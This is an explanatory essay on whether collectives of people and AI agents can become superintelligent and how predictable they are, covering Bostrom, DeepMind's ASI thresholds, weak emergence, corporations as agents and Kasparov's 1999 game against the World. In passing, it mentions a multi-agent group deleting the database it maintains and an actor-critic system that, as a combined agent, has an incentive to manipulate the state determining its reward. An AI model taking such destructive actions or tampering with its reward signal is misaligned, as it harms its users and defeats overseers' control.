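# Whether collectives of people and machines can become superintelligent, and how far their behaviour can be predicted

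## What counts as a superintelligent collective, and what it means to predict one

A collective superintelligence is a hypothetical system in which many smaller minds together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. Its members could be people, computer programs or both. Companies, armies and scientific disciplines are milder forms of collective intelligence. They all do things that no single member could do, and many of them now use software for part of their thinking.

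Such systems raise two questions. The first is how far a collective can exceed its members' abilities, and whether that could be far enough to count as superintelligent. The second is whether someone who knows the members well can predict what the group will do. Answering one does not settle the other, because a group may be very capable and still surprise everyone, or mediocre and easy to forecast. Neither question can be answered until its terms are specified. A claim about capability must state what the collective is compared with, on what range of tasks, and with how much time and which tools. A claim about prediction must state which feature of the group's behaviour is being forecast and what the forecaster knew beforehand.

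### People, agents and specialised processors

The members, or components, of a collective are of three kinds: people, agents and specialised processors. A person might be a physician who knows something about a patient that isn't in the medical file. An agent is a program that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. It might translate a large program from one programming language into another, running tests and correcting its own mistakes. Most agents today run on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A specialised processor is a machine that does one sort of task very well and nothing else. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example.

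A hybrid collective is a group in which people and machines both contribute to the result. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024), a review of research on such groups, distinguishes two ways of combining minds that writers often confuse. In the "wisdom of crowds", members judge independently, with little interaction, and someone averages or counts their answers. In collective intelligence proper, members work on each other's contributions and adapt to them. This lets them divide the work, but they lose time, computation and information in dividing it, communicating and fitting the results together.

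### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways an intellect might exceed the human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects and owes its power to their number and organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks qualitatively better, much as people think better than other animals. Under Bostrom's definition of the collective form, reproduced on the discussion site EA Forum, the whole system's performance "across many very general domains" must be far better than that of "any current cognitive system".

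Speeding up one person can help more than adding people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra people help most when they can split a task into parts and do the parts at the same time, as in a large accounting firm. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists such aggregation among the ways groups may outperform individuals, since many people get through cognitive work faster than one person doing the same work. The reading guide concludes that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could do, at least as well. It then considers the objection that groups often bring together varied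 knowledge and approaches, and replies that a single fast mind could also vary its approach from one hour to the next.

Bostrom separates the collective form from the quality form because some problems may not divide into pieces that lesser minds can solve. If a problem does divide, and someone can check each piece on its own, a coordinator can hand out the pieces, discard the wrong answers, and assemble the right ones into a solution that no member fully understands. Bostrom also describes problems whose parts depend on one another in complicated ways, with no intermediate steps that anyone could verify independently. The right answer to each part changes with the answers to the others, so a member who cannot hold the whole problem in mind does not know what to aim for. Such problems might also require a new concept that no member can form. He tentatively suggests that some strategic thinking,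 artistic creation and scientific breakthroughs involve problems of this kind, and he speculates that philosophy has moved slowly because human brains are poorly suited to it.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, because the job breaks down into human-sized pieces, but that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. This is a thought experiment, and a reader's comment under the article counters that many ordinary minds, organised cleverly enough, might imitate the workings of a greater one. Bostrom's own claim is narrower than the physicists example suggests. He speaks of a *loosely integrated* collective, and he allows that it could first amplify its own intelligence and then solve the problem. The reading guide describes the forms of superintelligence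 as differing in "direct reach" but having the same "indirect reach", because each might eventually build the others. A patient clerk with enough paper could carry out any computation by hand, so in a sense no computable problem is beyond people. The difference between quality and quantity therefore lies in what a system can do in a practical amount of time.

A real collective's success at tasks that people can split and check is little evidence of how well it would do at tasks they cannot. That success alone does not make it superintelligent "across many very general domains".

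### A bar set by ten thousand experts and more

Bostrom did not put a number on "vastly outstrips". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, proposes something closer to a threshold. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it matches median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaFold and AlphaGo, the program that surpassed people at the board game Go, do not qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain.

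These labels draw on a theoretical measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with AGI and ASI as two widely separated regions that need no sharp borders. They do not propose to calculate it.

In their illustration of the upper region, an ASI reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural resources available in 2010. It should also finish sooner, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 person-years over the decade, and an ASI would have about one year to beat them. The comparison is with the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire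 human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its most gifted individual or a team of ideal size. Nobody can run this comparison, so any verdict on a real system has to rest on an estimate of what such a group would have achieved.

Genewein and colleagues limit people to the tools of 2010 because a standard based on human performance rises as technology improves. People with computers, textbooks and good schools can do more than people without them. In the extreme case, people could reach ASI level on any task by first inventing an ASI and letting it do the work, which was not possible in 2010. Bostrom's wording, "any current cognitive system", sets no fixed date, so its standard rises each year.

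A moving baseline is a particular problem for hybrid collectives, because the same people and tools can appear on both sides of the comparison. A research team that adopts language models before its competitors might overtake them all. Once the competitors adopt the same models, the team loses its lead, even though it can still do everything it could before. A baseline fixed at a particular date would at least show that all the teams have improved.

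Genewein and colleagues also consider another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They think this sets a higher bar, potentially much higher, because people may learn to amplify their own abilities with AI. They decide against it, partly because its name could mislead. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, they would still be needed to direct the system towards purposes that people find worthwhile.

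A mixed team can meet one definition and fail the other. Suppose a team of people and machines beats the experts of 2010 on virtually everything, but does much worse once the people leave. The team meets the ten-year-expert standard, but its machines fail the obsolescence test. Applying either definition to a team that includes people stretches it a little, since Genewein and colleagues wrote about artificial systems. However, they allow that a single ASI may consist of millions of interacting instances, and they count coordination among many AGI agents as a possible route to ASI.

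### Better than the average member, the best member, or every organisation

Reports of successful groups often fail to distinguish between three claims that differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that the group does better than its average member. Suppose three people guess the number of sweets in a jar that holds 100, and their guesses are 80, 100 and 150. The average guess is 110, which misses by 10, while the three people miss by about 23 on average. The group does better than its average member but worse than the person who guessed 100. This is unremarkable, because an average of several guesses can never miss by more than the guessers miss on average. That guarantee covers only averaged numbers. A team whose members have to divide up a job and talk to one another may do worse than its typical member would have done alone, if coordination takes enough time and effort.

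A stronger claim is that the group does better than its best component working alone. This is called synergy, and it is not mathematically guaranteed. Whether a group meets this standard can depend on how the best member is picked. In a large group, somebody will come out on top partly by luck, so the member who turned out to be best is harder to beat than the one a sensible manager would have chosen beforehand. If a study reports only one of these comparisons, the same group can look impressive or pointless depending on which one it reports.

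The best component of a hybrid collective may well be a machine, so a study cannot show synergy unless it compares the collective with the machine alone. Cui and Yasseri use the term "complementary team performance" for performance that neither people nor AI can reach alone. Some of the research they cite in support found that mixed teams scored higher and understood their situation better than all-human teams. This is good evidence that the AI helped the people, but only a trial of the AI working alone could show whether the people helped the AI.

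The strongest claim is that the group surpasses every human organisation. Some researchers on hybrid groups have aimed this high. Cui and Yasseri quote the ambition to connect people and computers so that they act "more intelligently than any person, group, or computer has ever done before". Only this level comes close to what Bostrom or Genewein and colleagues mean by superintelligence, and a record-breaking result in a single field would still be too narrow to meet their definitions. Synergy is not enough, because three novices may together beat the best of the three at some game and still lose every time to a professional.

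### Capability, aggregates, actions and rare failures

"Predictable" also needs defining. Someone might want to forecast a group's *capability*. For a hundred agents that maintain a piece of software together, proposing changes and voting on which to accept, this could be the share of next month's tasks that the group will complete. Knowing the members is not always enough to forecast capability. Cui and Yasseri describe research on human groups which found a general factor of collective intelligence that predicts how well a group will do over a wide range of tasks. This factor was not strongly correlated with the members' average intelligence or the most intelligent member's. It was correlated with the members' social sensitivity, an even distribution of speaking time and the proportion of women in the group. If the finding is right, a manager would learn more about a group by giving it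 a few trial tasks than by testing each member's intelligence.

A forecast can also concern an *aggregate*, such as the share of agents that will vote for a proposal. Aggregates are often easier to predict than individual behaviour because the quirks of independent members partly cancel out. They don't cancel out when members copy one another or share a bias.

A forecaster might instead try to predict a *specific action*, such as which proposal the group will adopt on a given day or which agent will rewrite which file. They may know that about 60 of the 100 agents will favour a typical proposal and still have no idea whether the group will adopt a particular one, especially if the outcome depends on who speaks first.

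The last case is the *rare failure*, such as the group deleting the database it was supposed to look after. Ordinary testing can easily miss such failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, and the runs are independent, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong. Even 1,000 clean runs rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, so a system that runs a million times could still fail about 3,000 times. High capability does not rule out such failures either. Bostrom imagines an organisation of superbly coordinated knowledge workers who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but who neglect a danger to their survival and end in total collapse. He would call such an organisation a collective superintelligence if it were able enough, but he would not call it wise.

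### Weak emergence

A group's behaviour may follow entirely from its members and their interactions and yet be very hard to work out from them. The philosopher Mark Bedau defines this situation precisely in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system of small parts and a rule, the microdynamic, that determines how each part's state changes from moment to moment. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the system's external conditions, such as its starting state, "but only by simulation". Simulation here means applying the rule one step at a time, with no shortcut, until the feature appears or fails to appear.

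Bedau's example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies; a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Although these rules are simple, as far as anyone knows the only way to find out whether a pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino will grow for ever is to run the game. Running it shows that the pattern settles down after 1,103 steps.

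A later paper, Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, describes a simpler rule called "Spreading Life", in which a dead cell comes alive as soon as it has a living neighbour and no living cell ever dies. A single living cell grows into a square that gains a row on every side at each step, so after *n* steps it is 2*n* + 1 cells across. After 100 steps there are 201 × 201, or 40,401, living cells. Because we can calculate this without running the simulation, growth in Spreading Life is not weakly emergent.

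Bedau's other variants illustrate the difference between predicting aggregates and predicting specific outcomes. In "3-3 Life", where both birth and survival require exactly three living neighbours, every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few small figures that either stand still or blink. In "2-2 Life", where both require exactly two, almost every starting pattern spreads into an endless, disorderly slime. Anyone who has watched a few runs can confidently forecast the general fate of the next one, but must step through that run to find out which figures will remain or what shape the slime will take. Even the general forecast relies on earlier runs, since nobody deduced it from the rule. Weak emergence is therefore compatible with good statistical prediction, provided that the forecaster can observe the whole system and does not have to reason from the parts alone. The original Game of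 Life is harder to predict, because changing a single cell can alter the fate of the entire pattern.

Philosophers disagree about whether weak emergence depends on what people know or expect. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers counts a phenomenon as weakly emergent when it is *unexpected* given the principles that govern the lower level, which seems to make emergence depend on somebody's expectations. Critics have said that Bedau's definition, too, describes only the limits of our knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that objection and defends a reading on which weak emergence belongs to the system itself. Bedau replies that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. Bedau identifies this property with what Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility.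 He concedes that the boundary is blurred in practice, and he recognises a weaker kind of emergence in which a short cut exists in principle but people still have to simulate the system.

Collectives of people and machines fit the scheme imperfectly. Nobody can write down the rule that a person follows, as one can for Conway's cells. Copies of an agent can be run as often as needed, but an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently among other agents. Bedau makes the same point about parts in general, noting that when their behaviour depends on context, studying them in isolation does not reveal what they will do in every setting. He also observes that natural systems "simulate" themselves, in a trivial sense, by running. Watching a company or a mixed team at work can therefore take the place of a simulation. When a forecast based on knowledge of the members fails, the group's behaviour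 may be weakly emergent, or the forecaster may have known too little about the members.

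## Companies, states and research fields: are they superintelligent already?

Companies and states are the most familiar candidates for collective superintelligence. Some writers think they are already superintelligent, and that people have not noticed because they expected a superintelligence to be a robot.

### The case for organisations

The computer scientist Danny Hillis has made a similar argument. His *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015) describes governments and corporations as "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" that people have been building for a long time. A later talk, *Emergences* (2019), describes corporations and nation states as intelligences made of both technology and people, much more powerful than a person in some respects and much weaker in others. Before information technology, he says, most corporations could not grow very large without falling apart. Later they could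 fill skyscrapers with people whose whole job was to coordinate the company by telephone. Now a company can write its policies into software, which can prevent an employee from waiving a senseless rule for a customer, as they once would have. Corporations can also track the details of bills going through Congress in a way no citizen could, which helps them influence the government.

Hillis adds that these organisations have developed goals of their own, which don't quite match those of their founders, shareholders, employees or customers. He thinks no individual can control them, because of Ashby's law of requisite variety. As he words it, the law says that a controller must have as many states as the thing it controls. This seems too strong. A thermostat with two states can keep a room at a steady temperature, although the air in the room has an astronomical number of possible arrangements,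 because it only has to respond to differences that affect the temperature. Likewise, an owner may be able to keep a company out of debt, or close it down, without knowing what most of its employees are doing, though directing everything the company does would be much harder.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who took part in the discussion after the talk, was willing to call such organisations superintelligences but doubted that anything new was happening. She said the potter Josiah Wedgwood was already enforcing uniform policies in his factories in the eighteenth century, and that people on average became healthier and safer after industrialisation. Seth Lloyd, another participant, objected that life expectancy, nutrition and height in England had fallen between 1730 and 1850. Hillis replied to Gopnik that recent technology had given more power to organisations than to the individuals who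 might influence them. They disagreed about whom organisations serve, and settling that would not tell us how intelligent organisations are.

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander groups corporations with evolution and electoral politics as "non-human optimizers", which push relentlessly towards one outcome and ignore the rest of what people value. The people at Facebook know that friendships away from the screen matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Evolution does not think at all, so an organisation that pursues a goal of its own in this way may also be dangerous without being especially intelligent. Alexander was answering the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had compared superintelligent AI to runaway capitalism. He took Chiang to be using the likeness to dismiss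 fears of AI, and replied that fusion power plants would resemble stars, which is no reason to think that nobody will ever build one. Several readers protested that Chiang's real subject was capitalism.

### The Sumerian scribe and the arguing machine

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue from history that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, not from improvements to the individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than the difficulty of their habitat. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the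 economy, and they write that the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

The scribe's ignorance shows only that a system can work without each of its members understanding it. Few people understand what their liver does, but that doesn't make the liver more intelligent than they are. To be more intelligent than the scribe, the accounting system would have to solve problems that he could not, such as working out how much grain the city could spare after a bad harvest. Perhaps it did, but an official with all the totals might have solved them too.

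Evans and colleagues find the same pattern inside individual AI systems. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. In an earlier study, the team found that two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate as they work, questioning and correcting their reasoning from different points of view. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and the behaviour increases when developers reward a model only for correct answers. To test whether the debate helped cause the models' success on hard problems, the researchers prompted and amplified it. They conclude that it accounts for the models' advantage in accuracy.

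If they are right, arguing helps. But a single network produces every side of the argument, so the finding doesn't fit well with the prediction that the next jump will come from many minds working together. A model that can debate by itself gets the benefit of disagreement without coordinating separate members. Evans and colleagues would answer that the model learned to argue from text that human societies wrote, so its intelligence is social in origin. That may well be true, but the model can still work alone.

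They predict an intelligence explosion that starts with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem would copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results, and any copy that got stuck could do the same. They consider the older picture of a single mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". History is a doubtful guide here, because earlier humans couldn't enlarge or copy a brain and so could only increase their intelligence socially, while AI developers have other options. AI Impacts similarly notes that comparisons between human institutions and AI are limited, because people have no division between software and hardware and can't easily be separated into cognitive modules.

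The network scientist Petter Holme replied to Evans and colleagues in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He admires their work but finds the argument from human society "hollow", because groups can also make themselves stupid. His examples are the public debate about AI and academic science, where diminishing returns on investment suggest to him that collective intelligence does not scale well. Perhaps, he says, a surplus of collective intelligence brought humanity to its present state of knowledge, but collective intelligence and collective stupidity now cancel out. In that case, AI agents that have learned from this knowledge would not get much further than people. Holme does not claim to know this, and would like researchers to investigate it instead of relying on analogies with human society, including his own. He also distrusts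 promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in them, and Evans and both co-authors work in a research team at Google.

Diminishing returns don't show that scientists have become worse at working together. A field may need more people for each discovery because its scientists have already made the easy ones, and they will still discover more with those extra people than without them. Holme's doubts about analogy are harder to answer. They count against Evans and colleagues' forecast about AI agents, but not against Hillis's claim, which is about organisations that already exist.

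### Breadth, hours and the best member

Whether existing organisations are superintelligent depends on the task. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a corporation far outperforms an individual when a job splits into many parts that people can do side by side. On other jobs, it performs at best like a very able person, and sometimes worse than an ordinary one. He imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably not play much above that player's level, and it would lose to the world champion. He also cites the chess game that Garry Kasparov won against "the World".

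Robert Miles makes the same distinction in a video, *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. SpaceX can design a better rocket than any one engineer, so it is superintelligent at designing rockets, but only in the sense that a calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic. A company that had to win at the strategy game StarCraft would hire the best players and do about as well as they do. Extra staff can't make up for a lack of speed either. AISafety.info points out that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute, or play great chess at one second per move.

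Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. In his view, companies are often "strategically dumber than their smartest employee", and an outsider can often see a better way for a company to reach its goals than the one it has chosen. Yudkowsky calls an agent "instrumentally efficient" if people cannot find such improvements, and he knows of no method for combining many people's strategic judgement into an efficient whole. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, if corporations were instrumentally efficient, anyone could reliably get the best nuclear power plant that a human being could imagine by paying a company under a well-written contract. In practice, buyers of large engineering projects cannot rely on this.

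Yudkowsky also thinks that corporations are rarely hard to predict in the way that a much stronger chess player is. Anyone who could foresee all of that player's moves would play equally well. A corporation's plans come from people, and other people can understand them, except perhaps when the company's researchers have discovered something that nobody outside knows. Outsiders may still fail to predict a company's next move because they lack information, but seldom because its plans are too clever for them to understand.

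One objection is that groups can do more than work in parallel, because specialists can complement one another. A geologist, a geophysicist and a petroleum engineer looking for oil together have a good chance of finding some and producing it at a profit, but that chance falls sharply if any one of them leaves. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the project has three stages, all of which must succeed, and each expert has an 80 per cent chance of success in their own stage and 10 per cent in each of the others. An expert working alone succeeds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or less than 1 per cent. If three geologists each try the whole project independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.4 per cent. The mixed team of three succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, or slightly more than half, which is about twenty times as often as the three geologists.

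This is a gap in the argument that organisations add only working hours, and it explains why a company can be far better than its best member at a job that hiring more of the same people would not speed up. But past a certain number, extra engineers get in one another's way. The oil project also has to divide by expertise, so that the geologist can hand over a map that the engineer can use without being a geologist. If finding the oil required a single idea that nobody could have without mastering all three subjects, the team would have to wait until one of its members had learned them. Conversation might speed up that learning, or even suggest the idea, but it would not guarantee that anyone had it.

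### Designing an airliner

Yudkowsky gives designing a passenger aircraft as an example of a task that suits corporations. He thinks Boeing's best design would be far better than the best by a single Boeing engineer. The job requires experts on wings, engines, electronics, materials and much else. Even an engineer who could master every subject would not live long enough to do all the work. If a new airliner takes 5,000 engineers five years, that is 25,000 years of work, or 625 careers of forty years each.

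The parts of an aircraft depend on one another. A heavier engine puts more load on the wing, so the wing needs more material, which makes the aircraft heavier still and may mean it needs a more powerful engine. If every such change forced everyone to start again, the company would never finish. Managers therefore agree on limits early, such as a maximum weight for each part and the forces it has to withstand. The wing team can then work for months without consulting the engine team, as long as both stay within their limits. Engineers can also check much of the work piece by piece, by calculation or by bending a wing until it breaks. Coordination still takes some work, because the teams have to renegotiate when a limit turns out to be wrong, but they don't have to do this every day.

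The airliner is a strong example of synergy, even when the company's machines count as members, because a program that simulates airflow cannot design an airliner by itself. But it does not show that the company surpasses every human organisation, because other manufacturers also make airliners and an aircraft company has no special talent for medicine or law. Many companies with different specialities would cover more fields, but each would still do what large groups of experts can do.

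A more general obstacle to calling any present organisation superintelligent is that such organisations are part of the standard for superintelligence. Bostrom's collective superintelligence would have to outperform current systems, which include companies, and the group of experts that Genewein and colleagues use for comparison is roughly a large engineering company. It would be odd if a company far exceeded a standard it helps to set. Anyone who calls companies superintelligent must mean only that they are more capable than a person at many things, which few people would dispute.

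### When a group has goals of its own

Even if companies are not superintelligent, people often predict what they will do by treating them as single agents. An economist may forecast that a company will raise its prices because it wants more profit, without asking what anyone who works there wants. This saves a lot of effort when it works. One reason it sometimes fails, according to Yudkowsky, is that an executive may turn down a profitable plan because she would be personally liable if it turned out to be illegal.

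*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises an account by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit of when a group is an agent in its own right. The group must have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share beliefs or desires. A company might meet these conditions with a sales forecast, a profit target, and a board that uses the forecast to pursue the target.

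A group's decision can differ from what most of its members think is right. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a factory only if demand will grow and steel will stay cheap. Anna expects both. Ben expects demand to grow but steel to become expensive, and Carla expects the reverse. If the board votes directly on the factory, the proposal loses by two to one. If the board votes separately on whether demand will grow and whether steel will stay cheap, each passes by two to one, and the company builds a factory that most of its directors think is a mistake. Someone who knew what all three believed could not predict the decision without knowing the voting procedure.

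Jørgensen and colleagues define a collective agent by its behaviour alone. A group counts as one if treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal successfully predicts what it does. Much of their work goes into making "successfully predicts" precise, and they illustrate it with a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. One part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's is to predict accurately. The program as a whole seems to pursue the reward itself, although neither part has that objective.

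Testing this impression starts with a detailed causal model of the parts, in which the action affects the state of the world, which affects the reward. The model also includes each part's rule of behaviour and how these rules respond to one another, since the actor will act differently if the critic changes its predictions.

One also needs a definition of an agent. In the main version, a part is an agent with a certain goal if it always responds in the way that best serves that goal, however the other parts behave. This condition alone is too broad, because even a stone meets it for a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if it behaves differently in at least two situations.

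The next step is to build a simpler model, with a single decision-maker in place of the actor and critic, and a dictionary that translates between the two models. The dictionary covers events, such as actions and rewards, and interventions, which are deliberate changes to how the parts behave. The models are consistent if two procedures give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The first is to make a change in the detailed model, let everything settle, and translate the outcome. The second is to translate the change, make it in the simple model, and let that settle. The results must match for every change the dictionary covers, and also when nobody changes anything. If they do, and the decision-maker in the simple model is an agent, then it is legitimate to treat the group as an agent.

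Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor and critic pass the test, since the simple model is consistent with the detailed one and its decision-maker maximises the true reward. This explains why the combined agent has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world, which determines its reward, even though a standard analysis of the separate parts suggests that neither does. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member follows a fixed rule whatever the others do, because the group as a whole won't adapt its behaviour to a goal either.

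### Five countries and a thousand voters

We can't expect two models of most real groups to agree exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a simple model comes. They simulate five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point, and suffers from the total pollution of all five. The citizen's benefit is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. The experimenters then change how much individual citizens want to pollute, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculate the new result when every citizen votes in their own interest.

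The simple model leaves out the citizens and treats each country as one agent with a benefit of the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Each country pollutes until a little more would do it as much harm as good, given what the others do. This yields *q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*. With two countries, each with *A*/*B* = 8 and *D*/*B* = ½, each pollutes 2 units, for a total of 4. If a tax reduces *A*/*B* to 6 in one country, its pollution falls to 1.25, while its neighbour's rises to 2.25 because extra pollution does less harm when the total is lower. A forecaster who treats countries as agents would expect the neighbour's response without needing information about individual voters.

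The researchers trained a neural network to predict changes in the countries' goals from changes in the citizens' wishes. They compared the resulting forecasts with a crude baseline that assumes pollution stays at its level before the change.

| How each country decides | Error when countries are treated as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
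| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens, according to their own reports, and charges each citizen for the loss their vote causes others. This gives citizens a reason to report honestly and makes the country behave almost exactly like one agent. Under median voting, which adopts the middle proposal, the country behaves nearly as much like one agent. When a randomly chosen citizen decides for everyone, treating the country as an agent gives worse predictions than assuming that nothing will change. Some of that failure is unavoidable because nobody can tell in advance which citizen will be chosen, and assuming no change also predicts badly.

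This is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that they put simplicity before realism. They gave the countries goals of the same mathematical form as the citizens' goals, which probably made the forecasting easier. The neural network also learned from many cases in which the researchers had already calculated what the voters would do. For a real country, researchers would have to collect such cases by observing how it responded to many changes. The forecasts concern an aggregate, the amount of pollution, so nobody could use them to predict a particular citizen's vote or a rare disaster.

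Still, the simulation suggests looking at how a real organisation combines its members' wishes, because this can decide whether it behaves like an agent, even if the members stay the same. The software that Hillis describes, which stops employees from bending the rules, might make a company easier to predict as an agent, while a struggle between its executives would make it harder. A research field is a more doubtful case because it has no board and takes no votes, although Jørgensen and colleagues allow that groups without a leader, such as an improvising jazz band, might count as agents. One could test this by moving some grant money from one disease to another. If the field behaves like an agent that wants to cure as many people as possible, assuming this goal should give better predictions of which projects researchers drop and take up than assuming that they will all carry on as before.

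## Chess: people and engines playing as one side

It is easier to see what each member adds to a group in chess than in a research field, because every game has a result, most serious players have ratings, and an engine (a program that chooses moves) can play with or without a person. In the late 1990s a human partner might be about as strong as the engine, but ten years later engines were far stronger than any person.

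### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to vote. His opponents had about a day to choose each move, and the site played the move with the most votes. Four teenage experts coached the voters by each recommending a move. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, put the number of voters at about 5,000 and estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of them saw only the coaches' suggestions. The others met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

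Most of the voters were very weak players. On one move, 2.4 per cent of the votes went to illegal moves, according to Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World*. These votes did little harm because they were scattered, as a reader's comment on the essay explains. Suppose half of 5,000 voters pick at random from 30 possible moves, and the other half divide evenly between two good ones. Each bad move gets about 80 votes, and each good move gets more than 1,000. But this protection fails if weak players tend to like the same bad move. On move 46, 9 per cent voted to promote a pawn immediately, which would have lost the game, and on the next move 15 per cent voted for a different losing idea. A larger crowd would not have removed such correlated errors. The losing moves were outvoted only because most people listened to the coaches.

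Voting could filter out bad moves, but the good ones came from a few strong players. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old coach, found the most famous one on a pocket chess set. It was a queen move on the tenth turn that nobody had tried before, and it attacked two of Kasparov's central pawns. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), she says she checked it with her trainers and told another coach about it before the vote. She credits the fifteenth move to the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman. She settled on the sixteenth after the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman found a mistake in her analysis of another move.

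Krush also kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, so that people did not waste time on ideas that others had already refuted. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other three coaches agreed on something else. Her move won one of those votes by 42.61 per cent to 42.14, a margin of about two dozen votes in 5,000. For most of the game, then, the crowd relied on its trust in an adviser instead of working out the moves itself.

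Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn the game after its 50th move. On move 52 the voters rejected Krush's choice. Complete tables of such endings now show that both moves kept the draw, although Marko and Haworth thought the voters' move was probably the crucial mistake. The losing mistake was the 54th move, which Krush had recommended. Étienne Bacrot, another of the coaches, had suggested a queen move that would have saved the game. Trusting Krush had worked well for forty moves, but the voters had no good way to tell when someone else was right.

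One game cannot establish that large groups can solve creative problems "well beyond the reach of any of them alone", though Nielsen considers it convincing evidence. Nobody knows how well Khalifman would have done against Kasparov by himself, with a day for each move and a computer. The same reader argues that slow play narrows the gap between players, because they can look things up and move the pieces around instead of calculating in their heads. He struggles to beat correspondence opponents whom he could beat blindfolded at normal speed. But Kasparov also had advisers and a computer, and he read the bulletin board during the game. In 1996, an online crowd with much less help in coordinating its ideas had lost easily to Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, so the World's good showing in 1999 probably owed more to organisation than to numbers.

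### Two amateurs and three computers

After losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine but makes the final decision. He and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in León, Spain, in June 1998, and tied 3–3. "Freestyle" tournaments later dropped almost all restrictions, so a side could be one person, several people with several engines, or an engine running unattended. Players called a team of people and engines a centaur.

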